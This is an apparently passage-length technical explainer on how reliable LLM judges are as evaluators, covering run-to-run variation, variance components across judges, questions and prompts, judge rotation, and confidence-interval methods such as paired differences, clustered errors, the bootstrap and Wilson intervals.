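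Some variation usually remains at temperature 0. *MÖVE* still got different scores with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), judges graded Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature 0. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.877, compared with 0.945 for Gemini and 0.998 for Claude.

The remaining variation comes from the way providers run models. Their servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change how the calculations round off. If two next words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open-weight model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs at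 temperature 0. With software that keeps the calculations the same for any batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Evaluators who run their own judge can use such software, but those who use a provider's service usually can't. Some providers don't let users set the temperature at all, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes of GPT-5.

Temperature 0 can also hide a judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge gives every answer in a set a 60% chance of passing. At temperature 1, about 60% of the answers pass, and repeated runs show that the verdicts are close calls. At temperature 0, all of them pass every time. *GYROval* cites a similar warning from Miller, who studies the statistics of evaluations, that lowering the temperature may reduce variation only by adding bias.

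Haldar and Hockenmaier compared both approaches with human labels on SummaC. The figures are balanced accuracy, in percent.

| Judge | Single run, on average | Sampling turned off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

They conclude that turning off sampling, which is equivalent to temperature 0, makes judges less accurate, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Majority voting produces clearer gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points. A judge that reasons before its verdict follows only one line of reasoning at temperature 0, whereas a vote can outweigh an occasional mistake.

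### Consistent judges that disagree with people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people rated the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human rating | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
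| Average score above the human rating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. Noise in the human ratings can't explain much of the disagreement with people, because the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. LLaMA's agreement with people also depended on the subject, with a correlation of 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.08 on reasoning and 0.03 on mathematics.

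Both judges are small, and all the answers came from an instruction-tuned GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. Stronger judges might agree with people much better. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low temperature would make the identical scores unsurprising.

Random noise multiplies a judge's correlation with people by the square root of the judge's reliability. GPT-4o-mini's reliability (ICC) is 0.58, which gives a factor of 0.76, so a single-run correlation of 0.50 could rise to about 0.66 with unlimited repeats. LLaMA's scores barely vary between runs, so its correlation would stay close to 0.275 however many times it graded the answers.

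## Studies that vary judges, questions and runs together

Running one judge repeatedly does not measure the differences between judges, which can be much larger. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the variance in scores between judges was about 13 times the variance between runs of one judge. To compare all the sources of variation, researchers have several judges grade every system's answers to the same questions more than once. They then use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how much variance each source adds.

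### Splitting the variance

In this design, each score is a sum of effects:

score = average + system + question + judge + system × question + system × judge + question × judge + system × question × judge + run

Effects marked × are interactions. For example, the system × judge effect is what a judge adds to one system's scores beyond its usual leniency.

Three effects cancel in comparisons between systems when the same judges grade every system on the same questions. A hard question lowers every score, a lenient judge raises every score, and a judge that is strict about one question is strict with every system on that question. The other effects don't cancel. The following variances are invented.

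| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| System | Some systems are better than others | 0.30 |
| System × question | A system does better on some questions than on others | 0.60 |
| System × judge | Judges disagree about which systems are better | 0.10 |
| System × question × judge | A judge especially likes or dislikes one particular answer | 0.40 |
| Run | A judge changes its score when it grades again | 0.20 |

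The system variance is what the evaluator wants to measure, and the rest is error. Averaging shrinks each error by the number of independent draws of it:

error = 0.60 / questions + 0.10 / judges + 0.40 / (questions × judges) + 0.20 / (questions × judges × runs)

Reliability, calculated from the error, is the share of variance in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences between systems. The minimum detectable difference, also calculated from the error, is the smallest gap between two averages that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

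reliability = system variance / (system variance + error)

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

The factor of 2 accounts for error in both systems' averages. With one judge, 100 questions and one run, the error is 0.006 + 0.100 + 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.112. The reliability is 0.30 / 0.412 = 0.73, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.93 points. The table shows three ways to use three times as many calls.

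| Design | Calls per system | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 100 questions, 1 run | 100 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1 judge, 100 questions, 3 runs | 300 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 judge, 300 questions, 1 run | 300 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3 judges, 100 questions, 1 run | 300 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

### The single-judge ceiling

More questions barely help here because the system × judge variance doesn't depend on the number of questions. With one judge and unlimited questions, the other errors shrink to zero and the full 0.10 remains. The highest reliability that one judge can reach is therefore

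single-judge ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance)

which is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 in this example. The minimum detectable difference can't fall below 1.96 × √0.20, or 0.88.

If two systems truly differ by 0.93, the minimum detectable difference, the measured gap will fall below 0.93 and be missed about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 1.33 to be detected in 80% of evaluations, the standard that *JudgeSense* uses for its own effects.

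The ceiling also assumes that the evaluator wants a result that holds for other judges like the one in use. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on the method, explains that the evaluator can instead treat the judges as fixed. The judges' disagreements about systems then count as part of the result. This raises reliability, but the result covers only what these particular judges prefer.

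A judge's leniency matters when the evaluator compares its scores with a fixed threshold. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. With one model, one prompt and one run, reliability is 0.74 for ranking the texts and 0.67 for placing them on the scale. Agreement between repeated runs of the same setup is higher, at 0.91 to 0.94, because the model and prompt stay the same. Using five runs of that setup raises the reliability of the ranking only to 0.78, whereas four calls divided among two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88.

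### Ceilings on four sets of questions

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured these variances in about 350,000 judgments. The main experiment used 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges each scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand built a fourth set from questions on which systems' scores had differed widely in a trial, and used it to test a slightly different group of systems.

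Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak judge, an old model, and a copy of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones.

| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Current judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
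| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |

The last column assumes 30 questions and three runs. A reliability of 0.8 is a common standard. No set of questions has a ceiling that high with all nine judges, but three sets do with the six current judges. The ceiling therefore depends on the group of judges as well as the benchmark.

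Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench, however many questions it grades. But the estimated ceiling is only 0.002 below 0.8, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could easily be above 0.8. It is safer to conclude that one judge would need a very large number of questions, because each extra question helps less as reliability approaches the ceiling.

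Using more judges also makes better use of a limited number of calls. On MT-Bench, 120 calls per system gave the smallest error when divided among 30 questions and four judges, with one run. With 1,080 calls, the error was smallest with 108 questions, ten judges and one run. In the cases Anand examined, a second run was never the best use of the calls.

The extra judges have to be different models, because a model reached through two providers counts as little more than one judge. The copied judge disagreed with its original only 1.4 to 5.0% as much as two different current models disagreed with each other. Different models can also share mistakes. *JudgeSense* cites a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Generalizability theory can't detect a mistake that every judge makes, because it measures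 only disagreement.

The reliability of human graders also has a ceiling. In the SummEval news summaries, Anand found that the rater × system variance was 0.34 times the system variance for experts, 0.67 times for crowd workers and 0.07 to 0.13 times for model judges. These ratios limit reliability to 0.75 for one expert, 0.60 for one crowd worker and about 0.9 for one model judge. But the model judges' higher reliability doesn't make them more accurate. When Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of texts from 10 to 50, reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, while the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

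### MT-Bench's own template

MT-Bench's low ceiling comes partly from Anand's general rubric. Anand rescored the same questions with MT-Bench's own prompt template, which uses a 1–10 scale and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The table compares the rubric and the template on the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges.

| | General rubric | MT-Bench's template |
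|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Single-judge ceiling | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 | 18 | 3 |
| Minimum detectable difference, on a 0–5 scale | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The template greatly improved reliability and added nothing to each call except a longer prompt. It reduced the minimum detectable difference by only about 8%. Most of the gain in reliability came from spreading the systems further apart on the scale, which also makes a given difference in quality easier to detect.

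The experiment changed the wording, the scale and the reference answers all at once, so it can't show which of them helped. Its ceiling of 0.798 comes from changing the template, and matches the ceiling for six current judges, which comes from removing judges, only by coincidence.

### Comparisons in both orders

Anand also tested pairwise comparison, with four judges comparing 12 systems to a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. They judged each pair twice in each order. Anand dropped incomplete results, which left 11 systems and 19 questions.

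With win rates as fractions, the system variance was 0.0801 and the system × judge variance was 0.0011. The ceiling is therefore 0.0801 / (0.0801 + 0.0011) = 0.986, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.934 to 1. The judges agreed almost completely on which systems did better against the baseline.

This is the best evidence for pairwise comparison from a study that varies judges and questions together, but the study is small and its systems were easy to tell apart. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini and won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons. For the nine systems left after excluding the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 when the system's answer came first and 0.974 when the baseline's did. The lower bound of the interval for these nine systems was 0.824.

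Anand argues that even the lower bounds for comparison, 0.934 and 0.824, are above every ceiling measured for absolute scoring, and gives the range of those ceilings as 0.600 to 0.798. That range omits most of the results for the six current judges, and three of their four ceilings (0.829, 0.918 and 0.929) are above 0.824. Comparison may still be better for current systems, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Any advantage on the two best sets of questions would be less than 0.06.

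Judging both orders also takes two calls per question. An evaluator could instead use those calls to get scores from two different judges, which halves the system × judge variance. By the ceiling formula, this would raise the limits for the six current judges from 0.80–0.93 to 0.89–0.96.

The ceiling is close to 1 because the systems' win rates were up to 77 percentage points apart, so it doesn't guarantee that the evaluation can separate similar systems. With one judge, both orders and 30 questions, the minimum detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 points. An evaluation of that size would usually fail to distinguish a system that beats the baseline 45% of the time from one that beats it 55% of the time. The minimum falls to 10.1 points with 500 questions, and with unlimited questions it would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points.

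Measuring differences against the spread of the systems gives a rough way to compare the two methods. The standard deviation of the systems' win rates was about 28 points, so 19.1 points is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For absolute scoring with 30 questions and one of the nine judges, the minimum detectable difference was 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations. Pairwise comparison looks considerably more precise on this measure, although it was tested on more varied systems, and the nine judges used for absolute scoring include the weak and old ones.

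The experiment also measured position bias. On average, a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That exceeds the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Running each comparison in both orders corrects the bias. Subtracting the average wouldn't, because the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25.

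### Repeats that come from a cache

Anand's first attempt to measure run-to-run variation failed because the requests went through a gateway that saved each response and returned it when the request was repeated. As a result, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, and the run variance appeared to be zero.

Repeated response identifiers showed that responses were coming from a cache, since a new response should have a new identifier. Identical text wouldn't have proved this, because a judge at temperature 0 often repeats itself. An evaluator who wants to measure consistency should therefore turn off caching and record the identifiers.

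A cache doesn't change the single-judge ceiling, which leaves out run-to-run variation. The cache makes noise in the first response look like a stable judgment of that answer, so the calculation adds that noise to the system × question × judge variance. Caching is a much greater risk for studies that only measure a judge's agreement with itself, because it would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

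Some of Anand's judges also returned empty responses because the token limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. Counting the valid scores from each judge reveals this kind of failure.

### Exam questions with official answers

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that the choice of judge had almost no effect on the grades. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. For most questions, the judge had an official answer, a set of criteria with defined marks, or both.

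Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores. Differences in the judges' leniency explained 0.2%, and disagreements between judges about particular answers explained most of the rest. Stronger judges were not more reliable. The two most expensive judges that Lin tested had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.813, compared with 0.913 for the two cheapest.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six judges grade the same answers again.

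| Material given to the judge | ICC | Average score compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | |
| Official answer without the criteria | 0.888 | 1.6% of full marks higher |
| Question and answer only | 0.628 | 7.4% of full marks higher |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, but removing the official answer as well made the judges much less reliable and more lenient. On a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves, the judges still spread their scores for the systems' answers as widely as before. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread fell to about a third of its earlier size.

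These results measure agreement between judges, and no human graded the answers. Lin checked accuracy only at the ends of the scale. In the main study, an empty answer sheet always got zero, and a sheet of official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks. When the judges graded without the official answers for reference, the sheet of official answers averaged 95.7%, so they took marks off answers that were correct by definition. This loss of accuracy is small, but mistakes in weaker answers may be harder to catch.

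Three of the 12 questions in the test of the criteria were essays without an official answer, and the judges gave all six systems nearly the same marks on them whatever the rubric contained. The experiment therefore shows that an official answer can replace detailed criteria on questions with a known answer, but not that criteria are unnecessary for judging helpfulness or writing.

Lin also found no sign of self-preference. Switching from one model's judgments to the other's changed the gap between the two models' average scores by less than 1% of full marks. A study of only two models can't rule out self-preference elsewhere, but the result fits the idea that an official answer leaves less room for it.

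### Why the judge matters in one study and not in the other

Lin's 95.6% and Anand's 4.8% differ partly because Lin counts every difference between answers, including those between easy and hard questions, while Anand counts only differences between the systems' averages. In Lin's study, the six systems averaged between 79% and 93% of full marks, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The marks for individual answers had a standard deviation of 22 to 28 points in three of the four groups of questions. Most of the 95.6% must therefore come from differences between questions and from systems doing better on some questions than on others.

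Anand's ceiling depends on whether judges disagree about which systems are better. Lin's 0.2% measures leniency, which cancels when the same judge grades every system, so it is also the wrong figure to compare with that ceiling. Lin's judges seem to have disagreed very little about which systems are better, too, since changing from one judge model to the other barely moved the gap between the systems.

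A real difference remains, and reference answers are the most likely explanation. Anand's judges assessed open-ended answers with only a general rubric, while Lin's could usually check an answer against a correct one. MT-Bench's own template, which includes some reference answers, also raised the ceiling in Anand's study. The choice of judges may contribute too. Lin's six judges were two models, each run at three reasoning efforts, which should make them more alike than six separate models.

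The judge matters even more in a case Messing studied. Three judges with five versions of the prompt decided whether each of 141 answers was safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. A judge's leniency matters here because a safety rate is an absolute level. There was also no official answer, and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline refusals.

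As with any ICC, Lin's results also depend on how much the answers differ in quality. One of the four groups of questions had no published criteria, and its ICC was only 0.466:

| Questions | ICC | Average gap between the highest and lowest judge | Standard deviation of the answers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published criteria | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion with three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |

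The judges disagreed slightly less in the first group, but the answers in that group had nearly equal scores. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated this effect with a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

Anand found the same problem when comparing only the ten current frontier models, where differences between systems explained 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench. One judge would put neighbouring systems in the top ten of a ranking in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. A ceiling from a varied group of systems is therefore a poor guide to comparing two similar ones. The minimum detectable difference is more useful for that, because its formula leaves out the variance between systems.

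### Rotating the judges

Using several judges doesn't have to take more calls than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) divides the questions among the judges instead of having every judge grade every question. With five judges and 80 questions, the evaluator shuffles the questions and gives the first to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, returning to judge 1 after the fifth, so each judge grades 16 questions.

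In the earlier invented case, rotating three judges over about 100 questions gives

error = 0.60 / 100 + 0.10 / 3 + 0.40 / 100 + 0.20 / 100 = 0.045

Splitting the questions among three judges gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.59. Having all three judges grade every question lowers it only to 0.56 and takes three times as many calls. Having one judge grade every question takes the same number of calls as splitting them, but raises it to 0.93. When the questions are split, the same judge should grade every system on a given question, so that the judge's leniency cancels when the systems are compared.

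Zhu and colleagues tested rotation with five models that served as both systems and judges. They compared it with other ways of making the same number of calls, *B*, per question. Let *G* be the variance between a system's answers to the same question, *L* the variance of the judges' offsets and *E* the remaining noise. An offset is the amount by which a judge's average for a system differs from the panel's average. With *K* judges and *n* questions, and leaving out the variance from the choice of questions, the variance of a system's average score is:

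- (*K* × *G* + *E*) / (*n* × *B*) if all the judges grade each answer
- (*G* + *L* + *E*) / (*n* × *B*) if a random judge grades each answer
- (*G* + *E*) / (*n* × *B*) if the judges take turns

Rotation removes *L* because each judge grades equally often, so the offsets add up to zero. It also uses a new answer for each call, which reduces *G*. With a single judge, *L* stays at its full size no matter how many calls the evaluator makes. The next table applies the formulas to GPT-5.2's MT-Bench scores, where *G* is 0.076, *L* is 0.339 and *E* is 0.564. It also shows how often each method ranked the wrong system first among all five.

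| Five calls for each of 80 questions | Standard deviation of GPT-5.2's average | Wrong system in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.58 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.049 | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.049 | 27.2% |
| Judges taking turns | 0.040 | 20.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from using several judges, and rotation adds a smaller gain. With 50 calls per question, rotation put the wrong system first 0.2% of the time, while a single judge still did so about half the time. The top two systems were almost tied, at 8.75 and 8.72 out of 10, which raises these error rates. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations with larger gaps between systems, a single judge chose the wrong winner about 20% of the time and the other three methods never did.

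The table counts only judge calls, not the answers being graded. Rotation needed five answers to each question, whereas having all five judges grade the same answer needed one. This difference matters more when answers are expensive to generate. With one judge call per question, rotation needs one answer, the same as a single judge.

After rotation, a judge's strictness about particular questions remains as noise, which averages out over many questions. Biases that the whole panel shares also remain, because Zhu and colleagues define the right answer as the panel's average. An evaluator can't measure each judge's leniency once and subtract it everywhere, because it can change between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

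### Changing the wording of the prompt

Prompt wording is another source of variation that repeated runs can't reveal. To measure it, *JudgeSense* had 25 judges answer each question under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also received both instructions a second time, so the researchers could subtract run-to-run variation. The table shows how much further agreement fell when the wording changed.

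| Task | Format | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Score from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two answers | Comparison | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | Comparison | 3.4 points |

Llama-3.3-70B gave the same coherence score 99.2% of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 77.2% of the time when it changed. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer judge, the figures were 90.2% and 84.0%.

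The comparisons were more stable than the five-point scores, but that doesn't prove that comparison is the better method. A choice between two options leaves less room for disagreement, and the yes-or-no question, which is also absolute scoring, was nearly as stable as the comparisons. The number of options doesn't fully explain the difference, since coherence still lost the most when the researchers reduced its scores to two categories. Coherence is also a vaguer quality than factual accuracy, and the comparison tasks left out close cases. In the relevance task, for instance, each pair contained one passage that human assessors had rated fully relevant and one they had rejected.

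*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) used five prompt wordings and five judges on a wider range of tasks. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and averaged 0.40 across wordings. Agreement was higher on whether an answer stuck to its source (0.69) than on the general quality of a dialogue (0.26), which again suggests that specific criteria are more stable.

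Rewording can also change a ranking. When a judge ranked four systems, 43.3% of their positions changed from one wording to another on factual questions, and none changed on one set of dialogues. Each ranking used only 100 examples per task. Rankings on factual questions can change more even though factual criteria were found to be more stable, because a ranking also depends on the gaps between systems. If all four systems answered most of the factual questions correctly, a few changed scores could reorder them.

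Studies that change more than the prompt's wording find effects of different sizes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but that prompt also asked the judge to work step by step, and the answers were close in quality. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, while changing the temperature moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. The prompt's effect differed for other judges and systems, and sometimes reversed on hard questions.

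Messing's safety study suggests why rewording a prompt has no consistent effect. Wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the safety rate, but the interaction between wording and judge explained 12.4%. A phrase that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient, so no wording is best for every judge. Averaging over several judges reduces this variation too. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from the prompt changed about 30% of individual scores by one point, but a panel's combined scores hardly changed.

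Averaging over wordings can also improve accuracy. Subasic and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings on three datasets. Scores from the original prompt had correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 with the human ratings, and scores averaged over five wordings had correlations of 0.54 to 0.55. They also report correlations of up to 0.63 for a method that gives a score only when more than half of the wordings produce it. This method skips some of the hardest cases, so its correlations aren't directly comparable with the others.

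Five wordings take five times as many calls, and Subasic and colleagues didn't test whether five different judges would have improved accuracy more for the same money. Messing projects that, compared with one judge and one prompt, three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error of the safety rate by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. An evaluator can also add variety without adding calls by rotating wordings across questions, as with judges, as long as every system gets the same wording on the same question.

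## Calculating a confidence interval from the judge's scores

Before calculating a confidence interval, an evaluator has to decide whether it should account for variation between runs of the same judge, between questions or between judges. Each case needs its own interval, because an interval reflects only the variation in the data used to calculate it.

### Another run, other questions or another judge

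One formula covers all three cases. For n independent values with mean m and standard deviation s,

interval = m ± t × s / √n

The quantity s / √n is the standard error, the typical distance between the mean and its long-run value. For a 95% interval, the multiplier t is close to 1.96 when n is large. When n is small, t must be larger because s is a rough estimate.

| Number of values | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
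|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t for a 95% interval | 4.30 | 2.78 | 2.26 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

Suppose a judge grades one answer five times and gives it 4, 4, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the interval for another run is

4.0 ± 2.78 × 0.71 / √5 = 4.0 ± 0.88

Now suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions, and the judge grades each answer once. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on every question. If the differences have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.90, the interval for other questions is

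0.20 ± 1.98 × 0.90 / √100 = 0.20 ± 0.18

or 0.02 to 0.38. The whole interval is above zero, so this judge would probably favour A on other questions of the same kind too.

Finally, suppose three judges grade all the answers and find average differences of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. Their mean is again 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the interval for other judges is

0.20 ± 4.30 × 0.15 / √3 = 0.20 ± 0.37

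or −0.17 to 0.57. All three judges favoured A, but three are too few to show that judges in general would.

### Why one judge's interval covers only that judge

The interval from 0.02 to 0.38 comes from a single judge's scores. They show how the gap between the systems varies from question to question, but not how it varies from judge to judge, and adding questions doesn't change that.

Messing simulated this problem with pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The true value was the average over three judges and five prompts. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs but only 78% coverage with 2,000, because the additional pairs narrowed them around the average for that judge and prompt. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives a real example from the Arena-Hard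 leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79.0% ± 2 points with one judge and 49.1% ± 2.5 points with another, which moves it from second place to eighth.

An evaluator who treats the three judges as fixed can average their scores for each answer and then apply the formula to the 100 questions. The resulting interval applies only to that panel. If the averaged differences have a standard deviation of 0.75, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35.

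Adding judges narrows the wider interval quickly at first. Six judges with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.04 to 0.36, partly because t falls from 4.30 to 2.57. But this interval still assumes the same 100 questions. Allowing for both new judges and new questions makes it wider and requires the variance components described in the previous section.

Intervals based only on reruns leave out the most variation. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that tests coding agents without a judge, publishes intervals that include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

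### Subtracting scores question by question

In the 100-question example, suppose A averages 4.0, B averages 3.8, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. The separate intervals are 3.8 to 4.2 for A and 3.6 to 4.0 for B. These overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero, so overlapping intervals are not evidence that two systems are equally good.

The interval for the difference is more precise because the difficulty of each question cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation

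SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE is a standard error and r is the correlation between the two systems' scores. Here both standard errors are 0.10. With r = 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.09. An evaluator who treated the two sets of scores as unrelated would get 0.14 and an interval from −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero. Pairing needs no extra calls to the judge, only a record of the score on each question.

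### Repeats and related questions

If the judge grades every answer five times, the evaluator has 500 differences from 100 questions. The evaluator should average the five differences for each question, then use n = 100 in the formula. Using n = 500 is a mistake, as Miller explains, because repeats of one question aren't independent. A will usually score higher in all five runs on a question that suits it.

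Suppose the variance of a single difference is 0.81, of which 0.71 comes from the questions and 0.10 from the runs.

| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One run, 100 questions | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| Five runs, averaged for each question | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Five runs, wrongly counted as 500 questions | 0.12 to 0.28 |

Related questions cause the same problem. Several questions may concern one passage, or a benchmark may contain one question in many languages. The clustered standard error allows for this:

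clustered SE = √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²) / n

A deviation is a score minus the overall mean. A group adds little to the clustered standard error if its deviations cancel out, and a lot if they all have the same sign. Miller compared the clustered standard error with the ordinary one using results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

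### Resampling whole questions

The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. It also works for results that have no simple formula, such as rankings.

1. Put everything from one question into a block: both systems' scores, from every judge and every run. If several questions share a passage or template, put them all in one block.
2. Draw blocks at random until there are as many as in the original data, returning each block after drawing it. Some blocks will appear more than once and others not at all.
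3. Calculate the result, such as the average difference, from the drawn blocks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the results and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For example, suppose the average differences on questions Q1 to Q4 are 0.6, 0.0, −0.2 and 0.4, with an overall mean of 0.20. One draw might be Q1, Q1, Q3 and Q4, which gives (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.35. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases for this reason.

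The method needs a fair number of blocks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on sets of 100 mathematics problems, some of which were variants of the same template. Code graded the answers, so the test included no judge variation.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
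| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The cluster bootstrap had 53% coverage with 40 programming tasks from two software projects. Coverage was 0% with a single project, because every draw returned the same set of tasks and the interval had no width.

When there are too few sources to resample, an evaluator can multiply the width of the ordinary interval by

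√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ from other templates at 0.74. For ten variants per template, the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, so the 100 problems were worth about 13 unrelated ones. Widening the intervals this way raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets with few sources. An evaluator needs earlier results on similar questions to estimate ρ.

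Three judges are also too few to resample. Averages of values drawn from 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 can't fall outside that range, so the bootstrap interval is 0.05 to 0.35. It excludes zero, even though the formula with t = 4.30 gave −0.17 to 0.57. Resampling only the questions ignores differences between judges, and Anand found that it understated the margin of error for a single judge by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

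### Small samples and pass-or-fail results

Miller recommends the formula with 1.96 for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions, and many specialised benchmarks are that small. They simulated right-or-wrong results for systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

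The usual formula for a pass rate p is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). If 19 of 20 answers pass, it gives 85% to 105%, which is impossible. If all 20 pass, it gives 100% ± 0, as though 20 answers could prove that a system never fails. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

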